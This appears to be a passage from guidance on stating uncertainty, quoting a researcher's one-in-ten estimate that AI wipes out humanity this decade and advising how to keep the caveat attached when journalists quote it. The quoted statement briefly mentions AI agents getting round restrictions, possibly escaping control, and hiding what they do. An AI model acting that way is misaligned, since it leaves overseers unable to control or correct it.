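> My personal guess is that there is about a one in ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity this decade, though I can't calculate this from data. Some researchers who know as much as I do think it is far less likely. I'm worried because AI is improving faster than our ability to control it. METR's timed tests suggest that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, and AI companies' own reports show agents getting round restrictions. Nobody has shown in detail how this would lead to extinction, and nobody knows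 whether stronger systems would seek power. Companies are restricting their agents' access, and more than a thousand AI company employees have asked the American government to support work on ways to slow AI development. I would lower my estimate if outside testers who were free to publish gave much stronger agents millions of realistic tasks and found no attempts to escape control. I would raise it if agents got better at hiding what they do.

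The one-in-ten figure needs more care than a range for unemployment, which statisticians can calculate from a survey. If the researcher had written "between 5% and 20%", readers might have assumed it came from similar data. The word "guess" rightly makes the number less impressive.

Both versions are much longer than the originals, and journalists will shorten them. The Southwood group put its judgement that the risk was remote and its warning about being wrong in the same report, but officials could repeat the judgement without the warning. A researcher can make that harder by putting the main doubt in the same sentence as the number, so that anyone who quotes the sentence quotes both.
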